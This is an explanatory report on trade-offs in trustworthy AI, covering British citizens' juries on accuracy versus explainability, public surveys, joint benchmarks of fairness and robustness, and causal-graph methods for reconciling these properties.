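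The same scholars take up that question in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). If standards bodies define fairness themselves, their technical committees make a political choice without a democratic mandate. If they avoid the choice, they leave it to developers, as the current draft on bias largely does. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards instead require providers to test their systems and publish the results, so that people with a legitimate claim to decide what is fair can do so for their own circumstances.

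The bias profile would contain much of the necessary information, but only providers and authorities will see it. Napolitano objects that people can't contest a choice they do not know about. Publishing the profile would add little work, since the provider has to write it anyway. Companies would probably resist, because rejected applicants' lawyers could use it against them.

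## Citizens' juries and other work across disciplines

The EU AI Act leaves it largely to developers to balance accuracy against explainability. In early 2019, British researchers asked two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear several days of evidence before they vote, how to strike that balance. For medical decisions, the jurors overwhelmingly chose the most accurate system, although it gave no explanation. For hiring and criminal justice, most of them gave up some accuracy for an explanation. But the juries assumed that a full explanation lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the medical votes do not show that people would give up an explanation for a very small gain in accuracy.

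### Five days of evidence

The juries met in Coventry and Manchester for five days each. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied. The organisers chose 18 for each jury, matching the English population as closely as they could in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and existing opinions of automation. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with letting machines make more decisions without human intervention. Each juror received £500 for the week and £25 for expenses.

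In the first two days a statistician explained the trade-off and a lawyer explained data protection law. A computer scientist then argued for putting accuracy first, and a professor of robot ethics argued for explanations. Three independent overseers checked all the material for bias. The jurors then considered four uses of AI:

- diagnosing strokes from brain scans, symptoms and medical history
- giving priority for kidney transplants to patients with a low risk of rejecting the organ
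- choosing job applicants to interview, based on a company's data about past employees
- choosing people accused of minor offences for a rehabilitation programme instead of court

For each use, they could choose one of three systems.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A: rules written by experts | 75% | Full: people can trace the reasoning |
| B: random forest | 85%, like a human expert | Partial: which features matter, but not how |
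| C: deep neural network | 95% | None |

They discussed each case in small groups and voted anonymously. The last column of the next table shows how many thought it very or fairly important for the person concerned to receive an explanation.

| Use | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Hiring | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
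| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

### Why medicine was different

Jurors thought a fast and accurate stroke diagnosis would save lives, and an explanation could come later. They noted that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. Patients can't change most of the facts behind a diagnosis, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve or to challenge the decision. In criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations partly as proof that the system was not biased.

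The jurors also valued accuracy less outside medicine. In hiring, they thought there was not necessarily one best person for the job, and in criminal justice, some doubted the data. These doubts seem justified, because accuracy means different things in different fields. Later tests can usually confirm whether a patient had a stroke, but a hiring system counts as accurate if it agrees with the company's records of who performed well, and those records may contain managers' prejudices.

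*Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute, found that no juror wanted explanations in every context. Only one juror wanted AI decisions explained where people would not normally explain theirs.

The kidney vote is the least convincing of the four. One juror compared a transplant to a lottery, in which "you just need to know that you won", but a patient who drops down the list has a good reason to ask why. Another juror pointed out that hospitals have little data on how the sickest patients would do with a new kidney, because those patients rarely receive one. The pneumonia records had a similar gap for asthmatic patients. Some industry experts who discussed the results with the ICO doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined themselves receiving the wrong decision.

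### What the votes can support

System A makes 25 mistakes in 100 cases and system C makes five. In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 jurors chose A or B, accepting at least ten more mistakes per 100 cases than C makes in return for some explanation. This is strong evidence that they valued explanations there.

The medical votes are weaker evidence, because they show only that jurors would not give up so much accuracy for an explanation. The readable models in Caruana's and Bell's tests lost far less accuracy. A hospital can't learn from these votes whether patients would want an explanation that lowered accuracy by one point or not at all. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. The ICO also concedes that the jurors heard nothing about how robust each system was.

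The list of options may have affected the criminal justice vote too. Jurors could not vote to leave the decision to people. The closest option was system A, which used hand-written rules and was less accurate than a human expert. Some of its 15 votes may therefore have been against using AI at all. One juror doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend, and another preferred to rely on the custody sergeant's experience.

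The witnesses also differed. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and someone who supports people after strokes. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from rejected applicants or defendants.

With only 36 votes, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for the stroke result and 16 for the share choosing A in criminal justice. The preference for accuracy in medicine easily exceeds that margin, but the difference between A and B in criminal justice does not. In hiring, the Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. A difference that large in the vote for B would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time in any one case, or about 7 per cent of the time in at least one of four cases. Jurors also influence one another during a week of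 discussion, so the 18 votes in each jury are not independent.

Juries with a different brief raised concerns other than the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. In RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, jurors considering health care worried that AI would lack empathy. Those considering police stop-and-search wanted human oversight, and those considering recruitment wanted an outside body to audit employers.

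### Larger surveys

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. In the first three, participants rated how important it was that AI be explainable in 20 different uses, even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In the first study, parole decisions scored highest and organising photographs lowest. Whether the AI decided or only advised made no significant difference. In a later experiment, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

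In two studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that made people want an explanation most.

This preference was mild. In the published figures, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned towards explanation. The slider also favoured accuracy, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless. Nussberger and colleagues warn that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Stakes and scarcity had extremely small effects in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination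 of the two. People seem to react to these factors mainly when a survey prompts them to compare cases.

High stakes can't fully explain why the medical votes favoured accuracy, because criminal justice also has high stakes and jurors there wanted explanations most. The jurors' reasons suggest that it also matters whether the person can use the explanation. None of the five uses in the slider studies involved criminal justice.

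Other surveys have found that explanations matter more than accuracy, even in medicine. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites one by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6 per cent of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 per cent. This was a conjoint survey, which describes options that differ in several features and infers from people's answers how much each feature matters. The usual formula is

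importance of a feature = largest difference it makes to a person's preference / sum of these differences for all features

An attribute's measured importance depends on which options the survey includes. Suppose a patient values each percentage point of accuracy at 1 and an explanation at 15, and the survey varies only these two. If it offers accuracy of 85 or 95 per cent, explanation has an importance of 15/25, or 60 per cent. If it offers 75 or 95 per cent, explanation falls to 15/35, or 43 per cent. The same patient would also choose system C over system A in the jury, because 20 points of accuracy are worth more to the patient than an explanation. The dermatology survey and the juries may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

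The wording of a question can also draw attention to the people a mistake hurts. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes accuracy to participants as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, either 10 or 30 per cent. This measure suits a question about a hiring tool better than overall accuracy, which an applicant can easily read from the employer's point of view.

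### Language models as a fourth option

None of the jury's three systems resembles a language model. System C gave no explanation, whereas a language model can always write one, though it may be misleading, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. A misleading explanation would not help jurors who wanted explanations to prove there was no bias. Data scientists consulted by the ICO insisted that an explanation should truthfully justify the decision, not misrepresent the reasons to appease someone.

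A newer survey suggests that many people do care how an AI reaches its answers. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) found that 86.6 per cent of participants could imagine preferring an AI that reasons like a person over equally accurate alternatives. This is a weak test, since participants only had to imagine one such case. When asked about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, most participants called accuracy essential, and over a quarter also called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information.

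An explanation may not have the effect people want from it, as Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment showed. A survey of preferences would not reveal its actual effects, so developers also need experiments on behaviour.

### One decision, several kinds of expertise

Public opinion can help decide how much accuracy an explanation is worth, but not how much accuracy it costs. Each discipline can answer a different part of the problem:

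- Computer scientists measure which options exist and how they perform.
- Lawyers identify the options that the law forbids.
- Social scientists test how a system changes people's behaviour.
- Domain experts, such as doctors, judge which errors matter and what may have caused them, and can draw the causal graphs that some technical methods need.
- The public, and especially the people affected, weighs the values that remain in conflict.

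Suppose an employer in the EU wants software to shortlist applicants. The employer has records of 1,000 people it interviewed without screening, 200 of whom were suitable. (All figures in this example are invented.) Computer scientists train several models and find two on the Pareto frontier. The readable one would reject 36 of the suitable applicants and the opaque one 20.

The law then limits how the employer can use either model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects, so the employer has recruiters review every rejection. Social scientists test how well this works. Recruiters can see why the readable model rejected someone, and they rescue ten of the suitable applicants. With the opaque model they rescue only two. (A real test could show the opposite, if recruiters found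 the explanations too persuasive.)

Experienced managers examine the remaining mistakes and find that four of these arise because the readable model penalises any gap in employment. They remove the penalty and check that the shortlist is no worse.

| Stage | Readable model | Opaque model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| After recruiters' review | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| After removing the penalty | 22 | 18 | 4 |

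The employer can now ask applicants whether they would accept four more wrongful rejections per 200 suitable people so that everyone the software rejects can learn the real reason. This is a much better question than the one the juries faced. People could reasonably disagree about the answer, and further measurement would not settle the disagreement.

But the employer should start this conversation before it decides to score applicants with software, because they may object to that decision. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients objected to using software to score people for benefits, not to the choice between models. Applicants might also name a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

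### Why the disciplines rarely work together this way

Different disciplines often use the same word for different things. Van der Veer and colleagues note that some authors use "explainability" to mean access to a system's source code, others information about data use, and others the ability to contest a decision. A lawyer and an engineer can agree that a hiring tool must be explainable and still expect different things from it.

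HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026) reports on a workshop in Munich where speakers covered topics including regulation, fairness and robustness, but many researchers worked within a single specialised dimension of trustworthiness. After a talk on resilience, the audience asked how to turn the idea into concrete metrics.

Differences in how the fields evaluate AI make this worse. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, academic AI teams typically try to improve scores on standard datasets. Studies of attitudes, meanwhile, usually rely on imaginary systems. Neither approach shows what happens when real users work with a real model. Diprose and colleagues, whose survey van der Veer and colleagues discuss, found that 88 per cent of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but did not ask how much accuracy the doctors would give up for it. SEISMEC's *Why trust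 in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026) describes a proposed account, as yet untested, of how fairness, trust and understanding affect one another at work.

Companies often involve other disciplines too late. In March 2019 the ICO held separate discussions with data scientists, senior executives, and lawyers and data protection officers. Some participants complained that their organisations developed products so quickly that legal and compliance staff had no chance to comment or to make explanations a core requirement. Executives said the real obstacle was more likely to be cost and staffing than technical difficulty, which they said some organisations used as an excuse. Several organisations had not decided who was responsible for explaining AI decisions. The discussions included 43 participants from the private sector and 9 from the public sector, so the findings may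 apply less to governments.

### The THEMIS 5.0 recommendations

In September 2026, the EU-funded research project THEMIS 5.0 (2026) published 22 recommendations that address many of these obstacles. It advises developers to involve users, employees and other affected people early in development and to keep consulting them after launch. It also recommends defining fairness for each use instead of relying on a universal score, and considering the social and legal meanings of trustworthiness alongside the technical ones. Developers should assess ethical, legal and social risks continuously, including after release. The partners listed for the short version, *Building Trustworthy AI in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, include a university, a port, a medical school and IBM's French branch.

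This advice is sensible, and Amsterdam's experience supports continuing after launch, since the city found a new bias only in live use. But following the advice is expensive, and an organisation that already finds explanations too costly may not pay for permanent consultation unless a law or a customer requires it.

One of the project's tools, a chatbot built by the Greek technology company ATC, could make consultation cheaper. It uses everyday examples to ask a system's users how they would rank fairness, accuracy and robustness. But the users of a hiring tool are recruiters, so the chatbot would not consult the applicants the tool might wrongly reject. A ranking without numbers also doesn't show how much of one property people would give up for another. Someone who puts fairness first might still refuse to give up 20 points of accuracy for a tiny improvement in fairness.

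### Advice that authorities can ignore

The British juries had some influence. The ICO helped to commission them, and jurors met policymakers at a workshop in May 2019, according to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*. The first task in the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2023) is to choose which explanations to prioritise, based on the field, the particular use and the effect on the individual. This fits the jurors' view that the need for an explanation depends on context.

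The regulator did not have to listen, however, and Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after its council advised it to stop. A body that commissions a jury also helps set the question, so it can influence the answer. An authority could make consultation more meaningful by letting participants reject the whole project and by promising in advance to publish its reasons if it overrules them.

Juries are also too expensive for routine decisions. The 36 jurors were paid a total of £18,900 to consider only four hypothetical cases, and staff, witnesses and venues cost extra. Regulators could use juries for broad questions, such as what an applicant should learn after a rejection, and leave developers to apply the answers.

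Even a large and well-informed majority may not be entitled to decide for everyone. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a general right to an explanation may go against citizens' preferences and best interests, and that rules should differ between fields. Yet ten of the 36 jurors thought an explanation at least fairly important for a stroke diagnosis, and 13 thought so for a kidney transplant. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest using the most accurate system for the decision and running a simpler model alongside it. A hospital that did this would not have to overrule either side. Patients could ask for an explanation, but it would come from the simpler model, so the hospital would have to tell them when the two models disagreed.

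## Measuring the properties together and reconciling them with causal models

Patients and job applicants can weigh an explanation against accuracy only if somebody has measured both on the same models. Most studies measure one or two properties at a time. When a team mostly from IBM measured accuracy, fairness, explainability and two kinds of robustness together, no type of model did well on all of them. Such results show developers which compromises are available, but not why the properties conflict. Some researchers believe that causal models, which represent what influences what, can explain the conflicts and remove some of them. This works in a simulation whose creators know the causes, but with real data, people often disagree about what the causes are and which of them it is fair to use.

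### Four types of model on eight datasets

Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, trained boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on eight datasets. The smallest covered 297 heart patients and the largest 1.1 million American mortgage applications. The others concerned income, poverty, credit, medical spending and banking. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured:

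- balanced accuracy, which gives the common and the rare outcome equal weight
- disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other group's
- faithfulness, the correlation between the importance LIME gives each feature and that feature's real effect on the model's confidence
- resistance to attack, the average size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer

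For seven of the datasets, they repeated the tests on a different population. For example, they trained models on urban Mexican households and tested them on rural ones.

| Model | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Most accurate on seven of eight datasets; resistant to attack | Balanced accuracy; faithfulness |
| Random forest | Good on most measures; resistant to attack | Benefited least from bias correction |
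| Logistic regression | Most faithful explanations; often good balanced accuracy | Accuracy; resistance to attack |
| Neural network | Fairly good balanced accuracy on large datasets | Accuracy; faithfulness; resistance to attack |

Random forests came closest to doing well overall. Fairness is missing from the table because it depended on the dataset. On the bank marketing data, two of the models were biased against young people and the other two against older people. On the mortgage data, logistic regression had a disparate impact of 0.25, so it approved black applicants at a quarter of the rate for white applicants. Boosted trees scored 0.95, close to the ideal of 1.

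That 0.95 may be less impressive than it looks. Lenders had approved 93.6 per cent of the applications, so a model that approved everyone would be 93.6 per cent accurate and have a perfect disparate impact of 1, but would be useless to a bank. Boosted trees tended to have high accuracy but poor balanced accuracy, as would a model that approved almost everyone. Someone who saw only the accuracy and fairness scores could easily miss the problem.

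Singh and colleagues also applied reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, and it substantially reduced bias in every case. Reweighting usually lowered accuracy a little for the two tree-based models and often lowered it more for neural networks. Resistance to attack also tended to fall, sometimes markedly, but it rose in a few cases.

In the new populations, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent for some models and datasets, and fairness also worsened sharply. Resistance to attack dropped most for boosted trees and random forests, which had been the most resistant. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, because each run used only 20 records to measure resistance to attack and 50 to measure faithfulness. Logistic regression had an advantage on faithfulness, since it is already close to the weighted sum that LIME fits.

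### Choosing from a table of scores

*Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (Leon, 2026), published in *Algorithms*, reports a smaller comparison using 2,000 artificial cases. In the table, the selection gap is the difference between two groups in the share of cases predicted positive. The error gap is the difference in their true positive rates or in their false positive rates, whichever is larger.

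| Model | Accuracy | Selection gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.7% | 5.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Random forest | 92.3% | 8.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Boosted trees | 90.7% | 8.4 points | 1.8 points |

Leon's conclusion that complex models perform better at the expense of fairness holds only for the selection gap. Logistic regression is the least accurate model and also the least fair by the error gap. Group membership was correlated with the right answer in these data, so we would expect an accurate model to select the two groups at different rates.

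A team could start by setting limits. If it needs at least 85 per cent accuracy, only the random forest and boosted trees remain. If it cares most about the error gap, it then has to decide whether narrowing that gap by 0.9 points is worth 16 more mistakes per 1,000 cases.

The team could replace this discussion with a single score by rescaling accuracy and the selection gap so that the worst model on each gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaging the two. The last column shows the result of adding an invented fourth model that is 85 per cent accurate and has a selection gap of 20 points.

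| Model | Score among three | Score among four |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Fourth model | – | 0.23 |

Boosted trees win at first, but adding a model that nobody would choose makes the random forest win. With "equal weights", one point of selection gap counted as much as 4.25 points of accuracy in the first comparison and slightly less than one point in the second. Nobody on the team had chosen either rate. Leaving out the error gap was also a value judgement. If the team instead states how many extra mistakes it would accept to narrow a particular gap by one point, the people affected can challenge that number.

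The team also isn't limited to three standard models, because Rudin's Rashomon set may contain many others of similar accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search very large sets of possible models and can sometimes prove that, under given limits, no model in the set is better than the one they found. The team could use one to look for the fairest model within one point of the best accuracy. Software for one major class of these search problems has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but large models remain difficult.

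### Why separate fixes can fail

Cresswell argues that developers cannot make a system trustworthy by adding one fix for each property, because a later fix can undo an earlier one. For example, the standard way to protect the privacy of training data, a form of differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can change the model during training and then adds random noise. Records from under-represented groups often call for larger changes, because the model makes bigger errors on them. If the limit is 1, a change of 0.8 from a majority record is kept in full, while a change of 4 from a minority record is cut to 1. The model then learns less from the people for whom it is already least accurate. A developer can compensate by giving those people's records more weight, but the model may then memorise the records, which makes the private data in them easier to extract.

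Cresswell deliberately collected only harmful interactions, so a particular fix may still do little damage. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the side effects of reweighting ranged from negligible to large, depending on the model and the property.

He advises developers to take six steps:

1. Before building the model, list the relevant properties and rank them with the help of users and the people affected.
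2. Choose a measure for each property and automate the tests where possible.
3. Check how a technique could affect the other properties before applying it.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harmful effect would be.
5. After applying a technique, measure its effect on every property, not just accuracy.
6. Settle any remaining conflicts according to the priorities agreed at the start.

The fifth step could catch damage like the wider gap for parents after Amsterdam's reweighting, but only if parents were among the groups tested. The sixth step relies on a ranking without numbers, a weakness it shares with the THEMIS chatbot.

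Cresswell also wants researchers to build shared tests that score many properties at once, to prove which combinations are impossible, and to keep a searchable register of known interactions. He would like conferences and journals to allow longer papers and to reward thorough reporting of side effects, since they now favour short papers with record scores.

He considers the objection that no amount of fairness or robustness makes an inaccurate model useful. He replies that even the most accurate model is useless if the law forbids its use. This reply works only where the law sets a definite limit, and the EU AI Act mostly leaves the provider to decide how to balance these properties.

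### Requirements as demands for stability

Joint testing can reveal a conflict without explaining it. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, propose a general explanation. They restate each property as a form of invariance, a requirement that something about the model stay the same when something else changes. Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a protected attribute such as age changes. Robustness requires performance to hold up when the model moves to another hospital or population. Privacy requires that adding or removing one person's data make almost no difference to the model's behaviour. Explainability requires predictions to stay the same under irrelevant changes but respond to relevant ones in a way people can understand.

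Accuracy on past data can conflict with fairness, because it rewards a model for using anything that helps it predict. If older patients return to hospital more often, the most accurate predictions will vary with age, which a simple fairness requirement forbids. Binkyte and colleagues argue that many conflicts arise because developers apply such a requirement to every correlation with age, when only some are objectionable. Data alone generally can't show which ones, so the developer needs to know what causes what.

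A causal graph records this knowledge with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and it has no loops. A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, so it removes the arrows into that variable from the graph.

In the pneumonia records, asthma raised the risk of death directly but also lowered it by leading to intensive care. Sending every patient home is an intervention on care that deletes the arrow from asthma to intensive care in the causal model. Only the harmful direct effect remains, so the risk in the records no longer applies.

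### Blocking one path and keeping another

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In their graph, age affects readmission through laboratory results, through the type of insurance, and directly. They accept the influence through laboratory results because it reflects the patient's health, and they treat the other two influences as unfair. The numbers in this table are invented.

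| Path | Calculation | Effect on readmission | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age → laboratory results → readmission | 2 units worse × 3 points each | 6 points | Keep |
| Age → insurance → readmission | 50% more have poor insurance × 8 points | 4 points | Block |
| Age → readmission | Direct | 2 points | Block |

Older patients are 12 points more likely to return. Requiring the same average prediction for both age groups removes all 12 points, including the six that reflect poorer health. If a developer deletes only age from the model's inputs, the model can still use insurance as a substitute. With the graph, the developer can keep the laboratory results and remove both age and insurance. Older and younger patients with the same results then get the same prediction, but older patients' predictions are still six points higher on average because their results are worse.

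The choice of hospital also has two kinds of effect. Hospitals have different discharge policies, which change readmission rates, and different equipment, which may leave meaningless artefacts in the data. A robust model's predictions should depend on the policies but not on the artefacts.

### What happened in the simulation

Binkyte and colleagues generated artificial patients from this graph and averaged their results over five runs. For the robustness test, the artefact averaged about 0 at the first training hospital, about 1.5 at the second, and about 3 at a third hospital, which they held back from training. If readmission were six points higher at the second hospital because of its policy, a model could wrongly learn to add four points for each unit of the artefact. It would then add 12 points at the third hospital, whatever that hospital's policy.

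| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No correction | Competitive accuracy; worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Noise added to every feature | Less accurate; an attacker could still infer insurance from other data |
| Age removed and differences between age groups penalised | Fairer, but less accurate and more reliant on the artefact |
| Unfair and irrelevant features removed using the graph | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |
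| Insurance varied in the training data, with four extra simulated hospitals | Best on robustness |

Binkyte and colleagues disclose several reasons for caution about the graph-based method's four wins out of five. They defined explainability as the share of variation in predictions that comes from approved features. The graph-based model used only approved features, so it was bound to get a perfect score of 1.0. They measured both fairness and privacy through insurance, so removing that one feature improved both. The graph-based model was also the only one that had each patient's hospital as an input, which may account for its lead in accuracy. The researchers say the graph gave them the reason to include the hospital, but a developer without a graph could include it too, and a fairer comparison would have given it to every method.

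The robustness result came from training on more hospitals, not from the full graph. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and did not vary the graph or the strengths of its arrows. The most informative result is probably that the ordinary fairness penalty failed. It weakened the legitimate influence of laboratory results along with the unfair influence of insurance, and the model then relied more on the artefact. A developer who knew the graph could have avoided this.

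### Conflicts that a graph cannot remove

Causal knowledge can remove a conflict caused by applying a requirement too broadly, as the fairness penalty did. It can also reveal that one change, such as removing insurance, will serve both fairness and privacy.

But in the invented example, insurance accounts for four points of real difference in readmission. Ignoring it makes the model worse at predicting who will return, and drawing the causal graph doesn't change that. Binkyte and colleagues suggest aiming for accuracy under interventions instead of accuracy on past data. This makes sense for a model that will be used in different hospitals, but a hospital that only wants to predict its own patients' readmissions under unchanged conditions would still have a less accurate model.

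They accept that some conflicts remain. Stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and people may object on ethical or legal grounds to using a real cause. A causal graph can't change the arithmetic that prevented Amsterdam from equalising every error measure. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, a developer who knows exactly which clues an attacker can reverse still has to give up some ordinary accuracy to resist the attack.

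### Whether causes predict better in new places

Binkyte and colleagues expect causal models to be more robust, because a cause should keep its effect when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 real prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they trained some models only on the features that almost certainly cause the outcome and others on all available features, then tested both in a different population.

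The models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in both populations on every task, and their accuracy fell no more when the population changed. For one task, hospital readmission, only 5 of 46 features counted as clear causes.

Diabetes shows why causes alone may predict poorly. Only 4 of 25 features qualified as causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Nastl and Hardt treated high blood pressure and heart disease as consequences of diabetes. Consequences can be very good clues to who has a disease, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new populations.

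Nastl and Hardt emphasise that their results do not contradict the theory, under which causal features give the best worst-case result if features may change by any amount and the data include every direct cause. The real populations did not differ that drastically, and the data probably lacked some direct causes. In their experiments with artificial data, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. Developers should therefore test a causal model on a new population before they discard useful features to gain robustness, although fairness can still be a good reason to discard a feature.

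### Disputed graphs

Someone also has to draw the graph. Algorithms can propose one from data, but several graphs may fit the same data equally well. Suppose poor insurance and poor laboratory results tend to occur together. Illness may have made people lose their jobs and their insurance, or poor insurance may have led to worse care and worse results. The same patient records can fit either explanation. If the second is true, laboratory results partly reflect the effect of insurance, and a developer who keeps them has not fully blocked the unfair path.

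This problem arises with a well-known set of American census data, for which *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) describes equivalent graphs. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three algorithms to the same data and got substantially different graphs, with different paths from characteristics such as race and sex to salary. One algorithm left many of the relevant arrows unresolved. The paper warns that failing to find a path from race to salary in one graph does not show that race has no influence.

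*Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) compared six causal graphs learned from three datasets with two protected attributes each, and found that pairs overlapped by only 30 to 50 per cent. This is weaker evidence of error, because causal relationships may differ between datasets and the researchers' own checks suggested that the graphs were accurate.

Experts can draw the graph instead, but *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) notes that they make mistakes and the method is hard to scale. It also cites research in which minor changes to an assumed graph led to significant disagreements about fairness. Like Binkyte and colleagues, it describes combining algorithms with language models that suggest likely causes as promising. This may work better in medicine, which has a large literature, than in welfare applications. *Auditing Path-Specific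 Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) uses an expert-drawn graph of heart failure to check the algorithms path by path. This comparison can show where an algorithm's graph differs from the expert's, but not, by itself, which one is correct.

An incomplete causal graph may still help make a model fairer. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tested this on artificial data generated from graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows. Average unfairness was 0.264 for a model that used every feature and 0.203 for one that ignored the protected attribute. It fell to 0.084 for a model that used a partial graph learned from the data, and to zero for one that used the true graph. The fairer models generally made larger prediction errors. The results varied widely, and artificial data may suit the algorithm better than hospital records would.

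A developer could therefore repeat the analysis with every plausible graph. If removing insurance makes the model fairer under all of them, the dispute about the arrows matters little for that decision. If the result differs between graphs, the developer knows which arrow to study further, perhaps by following patients whose insurance changed for reasons unrelated to their health.

### Deciding which paths are unfair

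Even a graph that everyone accepted would not show that the insurance path is unfair. Binkyte and colleagues made that judgement themselves, and the right answer may depend on how the hospital uses the prediction. If it uses the prediction to turn away expensive patients, counting insurance against them adds to their disadvantage. But if it uses the prediction to decide who gets a nurse's visit after discharge, ignoring insurance hides part of the risk for patients with poor cover, so fewer of them will get a visit.

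Gaps in employment raise the same difficulty in hiring. An employer may regard a gap as legitimate information about recent experience, while an applicant who was ill may feel penalized for the illness. A causal graph can focus their disagreement on one path, and a study of past employees could estimate how well gaps predict performance. If gaps predict performance only slightly, the employer still has to decide, within the limits of discrimination law, whether that justifies using them.
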